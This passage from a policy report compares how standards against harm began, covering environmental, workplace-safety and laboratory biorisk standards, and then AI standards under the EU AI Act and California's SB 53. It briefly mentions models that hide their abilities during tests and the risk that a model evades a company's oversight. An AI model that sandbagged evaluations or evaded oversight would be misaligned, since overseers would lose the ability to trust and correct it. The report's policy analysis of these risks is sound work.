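| **Experts reach agreement while demand stays the same** | No change | Work begins |
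| **A law arrives while the science stays the same** | Work begins | No change |

The case of bias partly tests whether standards bodies take up topics because more is known about them. Researchers have developed several ways to reduce bias in systems that sort people or things into categories, such as software that screens job applicants, and ISO and IEC have published a technical specification on treating bias in such systems. Researchers agree much less on what fairness means for a model that writes text, and the specification does not specifically cover bias in language models. The harm is similar in both cases but the state of knowledge differs, which favours the explanation based on knowledge. However, the specification may also cover sorting systems because they have been around for longer and because discrimination law applies more directly to a hiring decision than to a paragraph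 of text.

But there is some evidence that rapid research does not by itself keep a subject out of standards committees. Blind and Mangelsdorf mention the interoperability standards for UMTS, a mobile phone system, which companies set before the market existed. Blind (2002), in *Driving forces for standardization at standardization development organizations*, found that German industries that spend heavily on research are very active in writing standards.

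But these examples may not carry over to safety, because safety standards may need more settled knowledge than interoperability standards do, even when companies want both equally. Companies can agree on the shape of a plug before anyone has made one, since any of several shapes will work if everybody uses it, but agreeing to use a test for dangerous behaviour does not make the test reliable.

Committee members' answers will not necessarily show why they support or oppose a standard. Büthe and Mattli point out that committees can overrule objections made without a technical reason. A company that opposes a standard because of its cost therefore has good reason to argue that the science is immature. As a result, interviews and ballot comments are likely to overstate the importance of technical knowledge, though some of the people who say the science isn't ready will be right.

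Incentives can also affect what a committee knows. If laboratories keep their test results to themselves and send nobody to the meetings, the committee may think a method is unsettled even though the laboratories already use it. A law that requires testing would contribute to knowledge about tests by giving companies a reason to pay for research on them.

Recording experiments, restricting access to models and reporting accidents require little new science. If technical knowledge were the only obstacle, standards on these subjects should appear well before standards on dangerous capabilities, even without outside demand. If neither kind appeared until a government or large customer asked for it, incentives would be the better explanation.

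## Case histories: how standards against harm got started

People may misremember or misstate why they wanted a standard, but the order of events is easier to check. If experts had known for years what a standard should contain, and work began only after a disaster or a new law, lack of knowledge probably did not cause the delay. Four standards ask organisations to bear costs partly for the sake of others: ISO 14001 on environmental management, ISO 45001 on health and safety at work, ISO 26000 on social responsibility, and ISO 35001 on laboratories that handle dangerous organisms and toxins. ISO 35001 is the closest to a safety standard for AI research.

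### Environmental management after the Rio summit

In 1991, as governments prepared for the United Nations' Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, ISO and IEC set up an advisory group on the environment. BSI, the British national body, published BS 7750, a standard for environmental management, in 1992. A year later the European Community created the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme. Companies join it voluntarily but must publish a verified statement of their environmental performance. ISO formed its own committee on environmental management in 1993 and published ISO 14001 in 1996.

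By the time ISO's committee began work, governments had made the environment a diplomatic priority and two schemes already existed. Even an exporter that cared little about the environment had a reason to want one international standard, because without it the company would face a different audit in each market. Abbott and Snidal's theory predicts this motive where countries' policies affect companies abroad.

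ISO 14001 requires an organisation to set environmental goals, commit to obeying the law and check its own progress, but it does not cap pollution. Auditors visit certified sites regularly, but losing the certificate harms an organisation only if someone else cares about it. Cihon says that environmental regulators are an important audience for the certificate and that the standard has spread to mid-range companies that do not advertise themselves as green. Some military bases and local governments in the United States and Europe have also adopted it.

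There is some evidence that ISO 14001 works. Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for each site's past emissions and compliance record. But all these facilities were already subject to the Clean Air Act, so the result does not show what the standard would achieve without regulatory oversight. Cihon points out that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expects AI standards to have similar limits.

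### Workplace safety: the rejected proposals

ISO's members voted on health and safety at work several times, not always with the same result, so we can ask what had changed between the votes.

Apparently in 2000, BSI asked ISO to set up a committee on occupational health and safety management. It wanted to turn BS 8800, British guidance from 1996, into an international standard that would not be used for certification. According to a notice from before the vote, held in the archive of the global trade union federation IndustriALL, an association of multinational companies had backed the plan in a joint statement with BSI. BSI argued in its proposal that ISO could respond to the market faster alone than in partnership with the International Labour Organization (ILO).

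The ILO is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards on equal terms. Its conventions bind the countries that ratify them. The ILO was already drafting voluntary guidelines on safety management, drawing on a review of standards and codes from around the world. According to IndustriALL's *ISO Health And Safety Grab Voted Down*, unions objected that the ISO proposal would conflict with this work and that organised labour was not represented at ISO. One of the federations that objected represented 20 million workers.

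ISO's members rejected the proposal. IndustriALL says in another notice, apparently about the same ballot, that ISO consulted 82 national bodies and that union lobbying did much to turn the vote around. It adds that ISO had rejected a similar proposal in 1996. A further attempt failed in 2007.

Large companies supported a safety standard and the people it was supposed to protect opposed it, contrary to what a simple version of the incentive theory predicts. The unions expected a weak rule to displace a stronger one written in a forum where they had a vote. The companies may have wanted that, or they may just have wanted one set of guidance for all their factories. The accounts of the campaign come from the unions, who had reason to exaggerate their influence, and national bodies may have voted against the proposal for other reasons.

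A disagreement about which institution should be in charge explains the result better than a lack of technical knowledge, since Britain already had a text and the ILO was able to write its own guidelines, which it published in 2001. The case also qualifies the point that those who bear the harm seldom take part in the committees. Unions could not vote at ISO, but they could lobby the national bodies that could, and a proposal needs a two-thirds majority. People outside the committees may therefore find it easier to stop a standard than to start one.

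### Social responsibility, without certificates

ISO 26000 covers how an organisation treats people, including human rights, working conditions and the environment. ISO's committee on consumer policy recommended work on the subject in 2002. The working group that wrote the standard included representatives of consumers, labour, industry, governments and campaign groups, and academics and other specialists. In 2005, ISO signed an agreement with the ILO to keep the text consistent with international labour standards. A large majority of ISO's members approved the standard, and ISO published it in 2010.

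ISO 26000 gives guidance and sets no requirements, and ISO says it is not suitable for certification. This probably made the text easier to accept, but it also removed the usual means of enforcement. A buyer can't ask a supplier for an ISO 26000 certificate, and a certification company has little reason to promote the standard. Consumer representatives got work started on a very broad subject, but the standard's effect depends on companies' goodwill or on outsiders who cite it when they criticise a company.

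### Workplace safety: what had changed by 2013

In March 2013 BSI tried again. ISO's *New work item proposal* (2013), the letter that accompanied the ballot, took no position on the merits but defended the right of ISO and its members to deal with the subject. It also relayed BSI's argument that circumstances had changed because ISO had completed ISO 26000, several countries had developed national standards on workplace safety, and ISO had adopted a common framework for management system standards.

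In 1999, BSI and several certification companies published OHSAS 18001, a safety standard developed outside ISO, and companies could obtain certificates under it. ISO's *Workplace safety standard gets expert treatment* (2015) describes it as the inspiration for ISO 45001. In 2000, a national body that voted against an ISO standard could hope to leave the subject to the ILO. By 2013, OHSAS 18001 had spread, so a vote against would have kept ISO out of the subject while private certification continued.

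Members approved the proposal this time. The ILO also signed an agreement with ISO in 2013. According to PSI (2016), a federation of public-sector unions, the ILO agreed to cooperate on condition that the standard did not conflict with international labour standards and that the ILO could participate effectively in the work. It is unclear whether the prospect of this agreement changed any votes. However, nobody had discovered a new way to manage safety at work, so changes among the institutions are a more likely explanation for the approval than new knowledge.

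The approval did not end the dispute, as the history of the votes shows.

| Date | Subject of the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1996** | Whether ISO should take up the topic | Rejected |
| **About 2000** | BSI's proposal for a committee | Rejected |
| **2007** | Whether ISO should take up the topic | Rejected |
| **2013** | BSI's new proposal | Approved |
| **October 2014** | The committee's draft | Short of two-thirds |
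| **May 2016** | The full draft | Rejected, with 28% against |
| **2017 and 2018** | The revised and final drafts | Approved |

EUROGIP's *Occupational Safety and Health Management Systems* (2014), a notice from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, says members thought the 2014 draft was incomplete. The International Trade Union Confederation had appealed against the draft a few days before the vote and was pleased with the result.

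In 2016 a small group of countries blocked the draft of ISO 45001. EUROGIP's *Negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard* (2016) reports that 58 national bodies had a vote and that 28 percent, or about 16, opposed the draft, including those of France, Germany, Italy, Australia, Canada and the United States. If all 58 voted, the limit was 14 votes against, so opposition would have been within it if two bodies had changed their votes.

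PSI had campaigned through its member unions for a vote against the draft, because it believed ISO was encroaching on the ILO's mandate. Others criticized the draft too. The vote produced about 3,000 comments, and 114 experts met in Canada in June to deal with them. EUROGIP's *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* reports that they spent a long time on the definition of a worker and gave priority to the ILO's objections. The ILO therefore influenced the text, although it had no vote.

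ISO published ISO 45001, its standard on managing workplace safety, in March 2018, about 22 years after members first rejected the topic. Auditors check compliance with the standard, and customers can demand a certificate, while labour inspectors continue to enforce national law. In 2012, ISO's programme still had no standard on managing workplace safety, even though companies wanted one and experts knew what to write.

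### Laboratory escapes and the biosafety profession

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) traces the first published case of an infection caught by a laboratory worker to 1893. A survey of about 5,000 laboratories in 1949 found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. By 1976 the known total had reached 3,921 cases, more than half of them in research laboratories. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first manual on laboratory biosafety in 1983, with detailed advice on how to build and run laboratories for dangerous organisms. An international text against which a laboratory could seek a certificate for managing these risks did not appear until 25 years later.

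That text came shortly after a series of accidents. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic had ended, the virus infected people in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Garbuglia and colleagues count six escapes, four of them from one laboratory in China. In Singapore, the SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus, and the laboratory had poorly trained staff, poor records and faulty equipment. WHO's *Biorisk management* (2006) says that the accidents increased demand for guidance and led governments to improve their biosafety policies. WHO's member states passed a resolution on laboratory biosafety at the World Health Assembly in 2005.

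The proposal for a standard came from the European and American biosafety associations, whose members specialize in laboratory safety, and from Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian foundation that sells certification. McAdam (2009), in *The Laboratory Biorisk Management Standard*, gave the foundation's reasons. The existing guides were often highly technical and applied to one country or region. Other dangerous industries already used management systems, and laboratories needed to assure the rest of the world that they had their risks under control. McAdam did not list the SARS accidents among the reasons, though he warned that poor risk management had led to drastic consequences.

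The sponsors chose a quick route, a workshop under CEN, the European standards body. CEN lets any interested group form a workshop, pay for it and write an agreement without the approval process for a full standard. The workshop on laboratories published its agreement, CWA 15793, in February 2008. McAdam counts 72 participants from 24 countries and says the organisers consulted more than 2,000 organisations and individuals. The main parties included the European Commission, WHO, universities, regulators and research funders.

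The agreement covers risks to staff, the surrounding community and the environment. A laboratory has to assess the dangers of its work, keep an inventory, train its staff, investigate accidents and rehearse for emergencies. It must also guard against theft and deliberate release. The agreement does not specify the containment level for each organism, which depends on the laboratory's own assessment and the law.

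The document was this vague partly because of opposition to it. KANBrief's *Anthrax & Co* (2009), from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, reports that German safety officials, industry and universities all rejected it. They pointed out that European and German law already protected laboratory workers, and that CEN's own rules ruled out workshop agreements on health and safety at work. A workshop's members can decide when a text is finished and need not consult the public. The document was published despite the objections.

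CEN's national members were also uneasy about the document's status. When the workshop renewed it in 2011, the members asked for "standard" to be replaced throughout with "CWA" or "Agreement". CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011) states on its cover that nobody should regard the text as an official standard.

### From a workshop agreement to ISO 35001

The next push came partly from diplomats. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors to check that countries comply. In 2009 the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders urged Belgium to look for new ways of checking, as he recounts in The Trench's *Increasing assurance under the BTWC through biorisk management standards*. His original idea was far more ambitious, but governments might accept a voluntary standard.

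Belgium's *Biorisk management standards and their role in BTWC implementation* (2011), a paper for a conference on the treaty, called for a global standard against which laboratories could be certified. It said that institutions in 24 countries were using CWA 15793, and that certification is a commercial activity that a global standard would make more viable. This points to certification companies as a kind of sponsor that the theory of incentives tends to overlook. They can profit from a standard against harm even if the laboratories that have to follow it do not.

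A German delegate spoke against the Belgian paper, but Belgium replied that Germany had already accepted it as part of the European Union's common position. The conference's final report then noted the value of national measures to implement voluntary standards on biosafety and biosecurity. Zanders believes this line prompted ISO to act.

Another, more practical reason was that the workshop agreement was due to expire in September 2014. In a survey by the European Biosafety Association, 72 percent of respondents said it was important or very important for the agreement to continue in some form after that date. Respondents were probably already interested in the agreement, so the figure is weak evidence of what laboratories in general thought.

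*An Analysis of Options for the Future Evolution of International Laboratory Biorisk* (Brodsky, 2013) compared ways of replacing CEN's agreement on laboratory biorisk. Brodsky worked on reducing biological threats at Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the American government, and he thanked a Defense Department programme in the paper's acknowledgements. *ISO/DIS 35001 Biorisk Management for Laboratories and Other Related Organizations* (Brodsky, 2019) explains that CEN could extend the agreement at once, but only for three years. An ISO standard would take two to four years and need a two-thirds majority, but it would have the widest recognition and no expiry date.

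The ISO project took longer. A timeline by Sandia National Laboratories shows that an ISO working group started in 2014, using CWA 15793 as its main source. The group belonged to the committee on clinical laboratory testing, so it did not have to persuade ISO to create a new committee. ISO's catalogue entry *Laboratory biorisk management system* shows that ISO deleted the first project in May 2016. A later project led to ISO 35001, which ISO published in late 2019, more than eleven years after CWA 15793.

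Scientists, governments and certifiers all contributed, so it is hard to say whether outside pressure was necessary. Belgium described the workshop agreement as the work of biosafety associations and industry, outside any government framework. That is partly true of how it began, and the agreement is the best evidence in these four histories that professionals can start a safety standard for their own field. But the work began after a public scare and a resolution by health ministers, and regulators and funders took part in it. Biosafety officers also differ from other insiders because a standard gives them more authority over the scientists whose work they supervise, while the scientists and their employers, whose side objected in Germany, bear most of the cost.

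### Why few laboratories use the standard

In 2011, Gary Burns and Toon De Kesel, whom Zanders quotes, listed the rewards a laboratory might expect from following the workshop agreement. Insurers might charge it less and regulators might visit less often. Other laboratories would be more willing to share dangerous materials with it, and it would have a better chance of winning contracts and research grants. All of these rewards come from outside the laboratory, and most depend on somebody asking for a certificate.

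There seems to be little demand for ISO 35001, the biorisk management standard for laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues report that its use is still limited and that governments generally do not require certification before they license a laboratory. In some European countries, no accredited organisation can carry out the audits. *Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification* likewise says that few laboratories are working to meet the standard. By one estimate, there are 3,515 laboratories at the second-highest level of containment, in 149 countries, and another 110 at the highest level.

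ISO 14001 has a similar structure to the laboratory standard, but it applies to almost any organisation, and many companies have customers who ask for it. A research laboratory may have no customers, and in a rich country it already needs a licence. The laboratory standard could add most where the law is weak. Garbuglia and colleagues report that of 34 African countries with at least one laboratory at the second-highest biosafety level, 32 lack biosafety laws, regulations or compulsory training. Laboratories there may be unable to afford the audits, so any demand is likely to come from foreign funders. In July 2025, for example, a European Union programme trained 22 biosafety officers, managers and regulators from East and Central Africa in the standard, according to the EU CBRN Centres of Excellence (2025).

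Work on the standard still continues. ABSA International (2026), the American biosafety association, reports that in January ISO published guidance on how to apply ISO 35001, which the association's members had helped to draft. A revision of the standard itself began in March and should be finished by November 2028. Committed professionals can evidently keep working on a standard for years without much demand for it, but getting laboratories to adopt it is harder.

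### Whether research standards have a precedent

Cihon wrote in April 2019 that standards to govern approaches to fundamental research "are without precedent". Read broadly, this claim was wrong. Eleven years earlier, CWA 15793 had set out how to run a laboratory safely, and it applied whether or not the work led to a product. Cihon's own report mentions safety standards for "biological lab processes", but the example it cites, ISO 10993, instead deals with whether medical devices harm the body.

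In a narrow sense, Cihon was right that no international standard in force covered the conduct of fundamental research. When he wrote, CWA 15793 had expired and ISO 35001 was still a draft. Neither document specifies which questions scientists may investigate or which experiments are too dangerous to attempt. Both deal with the handling of organisms for any purpose, and they apply to hospitals and vaccine factories as well as research institutes. But Cihon overlooked the closest precedent for a standard on fundamental research.

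The precedent matters for AI because it shows how much a committee can do without settling the science. Countries disagree about how to handle the virus that causes Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, which can be fatal. Germany and Italy recommend the highest containment level for diagnostic work, the United States allows the next level down, and Bulgaria recommends the level below that. ISO 35001 requires a laboratory to assess the risk, write down its decision and check that its staff follow it, without resolving which country is right. A standard for AI laboratories could set the same requirements while researchers still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous.

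The comparison has limits. Biologists can usually name the organism in a freezer, and health agencies have sorted known organisms into four risk groups. An AI laboratory may not know what a new model can do until after training. Biologists also exchange samples, so they have a practical reason to ask how a partner stores them. AI companies that keep their most capable models to themselves have less reason to ask one another such questions.

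### What set each standard off

The table compares the events that came before each standard with the knowledge that was already available.

| Standard | Who started it | What came shortly before | Existing texts to build on | Who can demand compliance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 14001 (1996)** | ISO and IEC's advisory group, with BSI as a forerunner | The Rio summit and new British and European schemes | BS 7750 | Customers and public bodies |
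| **ISO 26000 (2010)** | ISO's consumer committee | Public concern about the conduct of large companies | ILO conventions and other international codes | Nobody, through certification |
| **ISO 45001 (2018)** | BSI | The spread of a private standard, and cooperation with the ILO | BS 8800, OHSAS 18001 and the ILO's guidelines | Customers |
| **CWA 15793 (2008) and ISO 35001 (2019)** | Biosafety associations and a certifier, later joined by governments | Escapes of SARS, a World Health Assembly resolution and treaty talks | WHO's manual, and CWA 15793 for ISO 35001 | Funders and partners, though few do |

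In all four cases the committee could build on an earlier text, which supports the idea that a standard needs some settled knowledge. But the long gaps before ISO 45001 and ISO 35001 show that such knowledge isn't enough. No new law was the immediate trigger for any of the four. Governments had more influence through summits, resolutions and voluntary schemes, and in Germany existing law gave opponents an argument against the laboratory agreement.

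Four cases can't show how often such events lead to a standard. They are also a biased sample, because people write histories of standards that exist. Another hazard may have had accidents, a summit and willing experts and still have no standard. The failed ballots on workplace safety partly correct for this bias because they show unsuccessful attempts on the same topic, but they cover only one subject.

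Triggers are also easy to find in hindsight. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, an average of 14 a year. Whenever the biosafety associations had started work, they would have had a recent accident to point to. The SARS escapes are a more convincing cause than most because WHO recorded governments' reactions at the time. By contrast, the Estonian national body, EVS, named SARS as one of the reasons for ISO 35001 only after the standard was published, when a new coronavirus was already in the news (*Improving biosecurity with first international standard for biorisk management*, 2020).

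## Comparison: AI standards with and without a law behind them

Organisations have written AI standards in recent years for quite different reasons. Companies made protocols for AI agents because they needed them. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 largely for organisations that want to show customers how they manage AI. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act because the European Commission asked them to. These cases allow only a rough comparison because their subjects also differ, and some subjects are much harder to write standards for than others.

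### Protocols that companies wrote for themselves

A chatbot that only answers questions has little need to connect to other companies' software, because a person types the question and reads the answer. An AI agent carries out tasks, such as changing a booking or fixing an error in a program, so it has to use calendars, databases and other tools that its developer did not make. Agents have therefore created the demand for interoperability that Roberts and Ziosi found largely missing in earlier AI.

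Suppose ten AI applications each need to work with 1,000 tools. If every pair needs its own connector, that takes 10,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. A tool maker that adopts the protocol reaches all ten applications at once, so tool makers have the same kind of incentive to adopt it as they do with other network standards.

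Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol for this purpose in November 2024. An application that uses it can request a description of a tool and the information the tool needs from a server (a program that gives access to the tool). The model chooses an action, the application sends the request in the agreed format, and the server returns the result. The application's developer doesn't need to know about the tool beforehand.

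Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers after a year, and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits that developers use with the protocol. The number of users is much smaller than the number of downloads because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly. The protocol's adoption by ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, all competitors of Anthropic's Claude, is better evidence of wide use.

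OpenAI and Google could have insisted on their own formats, but by following Anthropic they gained access to the tools that already worked with its protocol. Farrell and Simcoe describe this route to compatibility as following a leader. The risk for followers is that the leader could later change the format to suit itself. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source software that many companies share. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund.

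According to The Stack, a technology news site, eight companies each paid $350,000 for influence over the Agentic AI Foundation's direction, budget and choice of projects. The total of $2.8 million is roughly what the European Union gives consumer, environmental and trade union groups in a year for all their work on standards. The foundation announced 97 more members in early 2026, and nobody had to fine or reward these companies to make them take part.

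Google released a second protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025, for agents that work with other companies' agents. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, and another agent can give it a task and track the task's progress. Google named more than 50 supporting companies at launch and transferred the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June.

Both protocols developed outside ISO, IEC and IEEE. At its October 2025 plenary, SC 42 was still planning to add terms about agents to two existing standards, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Neither protocol was a standard by ISO and IEC's definition when its sponsor released it, because no recognised body had approved it by consensus. Counts based on the formal bodies' catalogues therefore leave out one of the clearest cases of companies agreeing on common rules unprompted.

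The two protocols probably make this kind of work look easier than it is, since few people remember the company formats that nobody adopted. The protocols also deal with some kinds of harm better than others. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol added a way to identify servers, which should help protect users from impostors. Companies want this protection too, because a business will not connect its payroll to a tool it cannot trust. They have less reason to protect people who are affected by an agent but are not any company's customers.

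### ISO/IEC 42001 and the customers who ask for it

SC 42 began work on ISO/IEC 42001 around 2020 and published it in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, assess the risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation then chooses controls, such as keeping records of its data or checking a system before release. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. It also has to train its staff, audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

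An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. SC 42 published its requirements for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025, after the first companies had obtained their certificates.

Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and the Indian technology company Infosys as users of the standard. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also announced certificates. All of these companies sell to other businesses, which fits the idea that the pressure to adopt the standard comes from customers. No public dataset records who has adopted which standards, so it is unknown how widely this one has spread.

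Customers have little reason to ask about a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains little about one. It does not list dangerous capabilities or set a limit on acceptable risk. Each organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers, so an AI laboratory could obtain a certificate for the service it sells and leave out its research.

*Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares international risk management standards with the safety frameworks that leading AI developers have written for themselves. The frameworks name particular dangers and set capability thresholds. A developer might promise stronger safeguards once a model can give real help with making a biological weapon. But the frameworks often don't define risk or explain why a threshold is where it is. The international standards are more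 systematic about such things, but they are often abstract, their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind, and committees update them slowly.

People outside the industry have tried to combine the two. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts general guidance from ISO/IEC 23894 and the American standards agency NIST. It advises developers to set limits on acceptable risk and to check them before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development. It also covers models that hide their abilities during a test. Most of the team worked at the University of California, Berkeley, so outsiders can evidently supply a text on severe risks, but a laboratory loses little by ignoring this one.

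### Why Europe wanted different texts

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
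- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements

CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards as European ones, and they have done so with some of SC 42's. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found SC 42's texts insufficient for many of the ten topics. Its 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, explains that these texts tend to protect the aims of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

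The difference begins with the definition of risk. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year, who never learn why, the employer may still fill its posts with good people. The tool then hardly affects the employer's objectives, but the harm to the applicants still counts towards its risk under the Act's definition.

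ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider effects on individuals and society, but the organisation decides what to do about them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the EU AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

The JRC also objected that SC 42's texts concentrate on organisations, whereas the Act regulates particular systems, and that many of the texts offer only guidance, which a company cannot use to claim the presumption that it complies with the law. It added that international standards did not yet address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. When the Commission renewed its request, it told CEN and CENELEC not to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts unless these were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

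### The missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the first request's deadline of April 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave them until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, and they missed that date too. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted exceptional measures. JTC 21 would set up small groups to finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could be published without a final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target.

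EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be completed. The working group agreed on its draft unanimously in October 2025, members approved it the following June, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. In October 2026, almost three and a half years after the first request, the Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gave companies the presumption of conformity.

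It was still the only one that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing the Parliament keeps up to date. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several others may not arrive until April 2027 and that the Commission is drafting guidelines to use in the meantime. The request, as adopted in 2025, expires on 28 February 2027.

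In 2026 the EU amended the law to postpone its duties for uses such as recruitment and education by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and its duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. One reason given in the amendment is that the standards were still missing, although the Commission had set deadlines to make them fit the law's original timetable.

Drafters faced several difficulties, only some of which came from unsettled science. The JRC reports that committee members often struggled to agree on which new projects they needed and what each should cover. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality infrastructure, lists the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and requirements in the Act that no existing project covered. In a later article, Smith adds that hundreds of experts quarrelled over working methods,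 participation and governance.

Companies' incentives may also have slowed the drafting. Once legislators accept missing standards as a reason to postpone the Act's requirements, a company that would rather comply later benefits from slow drafting. There is no good public evidence that anyone held up the work on purpose, but the Act gave companies less reason to hurry than its original deadlines suggest.

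### Whether the law changed the topics

Legal demand delayed work on other AI topics. The clearest evidence is a September 2025 decision by CEN and CENELEC's technical board to stop registering proposals for AI standards that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have gone through public enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. ETUC reports that the board acknowledged that some of these proposals responded to market needs.

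However, most of the ten requested topics were not new to standards committees. SC 42 has projects or published texts on data quality, transparency, human oversight and the robustness of neural networks, and it shares a project on record keeping with JTC 21. Before the pause, the law also did not limit JTC 21 to the requested topics. Its members had taken up a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which is not on the Commission's list.

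The environmental effects of AI are an in-between case. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* reproduces a provision that the Commission's requests should also cover the energy and other resources that AI systems use. This is not among the ten topics in the 2025 request, but JTC 21's members still approved a proposal for guidelines and metrics on it. They may have done so because of the Act, because of their own concerns, or because companies wanted a common way to measure energy use.

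Quality management allows a closer comparison, because ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 cover similar ground but only the second has a law behind it. SC 42 took three to four years over its standard and CEN and CENELEC took about as long, so the law does not seem to have affected the speed much, but it changed the purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own policy, whereas EN 18286 sets out what a provider must do to meet the Act's requirements. The two overlap enough that BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) offers companies that use ISO/IEC 42001 a mapping from their existing system to the Act's obligations.

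On this evidence, the law had a modest effect on which subjects European committees took up and a large effect on what their standards had to achieve. For example, SC 42's document on human oversight offers guidance, while the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for specifications that a company could use to show that it complies with the law.

### A code of practice for frontier models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to the public. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added these rules after the Commission's original proposal, and the requests to CEN and CENELEC do not cover them.

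The rules took effect in August 2025, a year after the Act did. That was too soon to finish a formal standard, so the Act provides for a code of practice. Independent experts chosen by the Commission began work on it in September 2024, took comments from about a thousand participants, and published the final text in July 2025. Most of the leading Western developers signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

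Part of the code resembles an ordinary management standard. One of its commitments requires a developer to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, finds that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also provides a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities, because that part of the code most needed clarification.

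Such rules need little new science, so technical uncertainty cannot fully explain why no formal standard for frontier models contains them. The Commission had not requested any such standard by October 2026. The Act requires it to request standards for high-risk AI without undue delay, but for general-purpose models only "as applicable", which leaves it some discretion. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reports that the Commission wants to see how the code works first and that companies may lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

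The uncertainty arises because a company that follows the code can use it to show compliance, but does not gain the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. This has mattered more since the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

A request from the European Commission would not remove the technical difficulty. In its request on high-risk AI, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to take account of the state of the art, which it defined as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, not necessarily including the latest experimental research. If it used the same definition for frontier models, a standard could cover responsibilities and records fairly soon, but many tests for dangerous capabilities would have to wait.

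### California's SB 53 and models used in-house

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company incorporates national and international standards and practices the industry agrees on. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

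SB 53 does not name a standard or require companies to adopt one. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it had considered the existing standards and found few that suited frontier models. But if a developer's framework commits it to a particular standard, it may face a penalty for departing from that standard. The law therefore creates a use for a frontier safety standard without specifying its contents. The American project INCITS 594202x might eventually produce such a standard.

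The two laws treat models that companies use only internally very differently. Under SB 53, the framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

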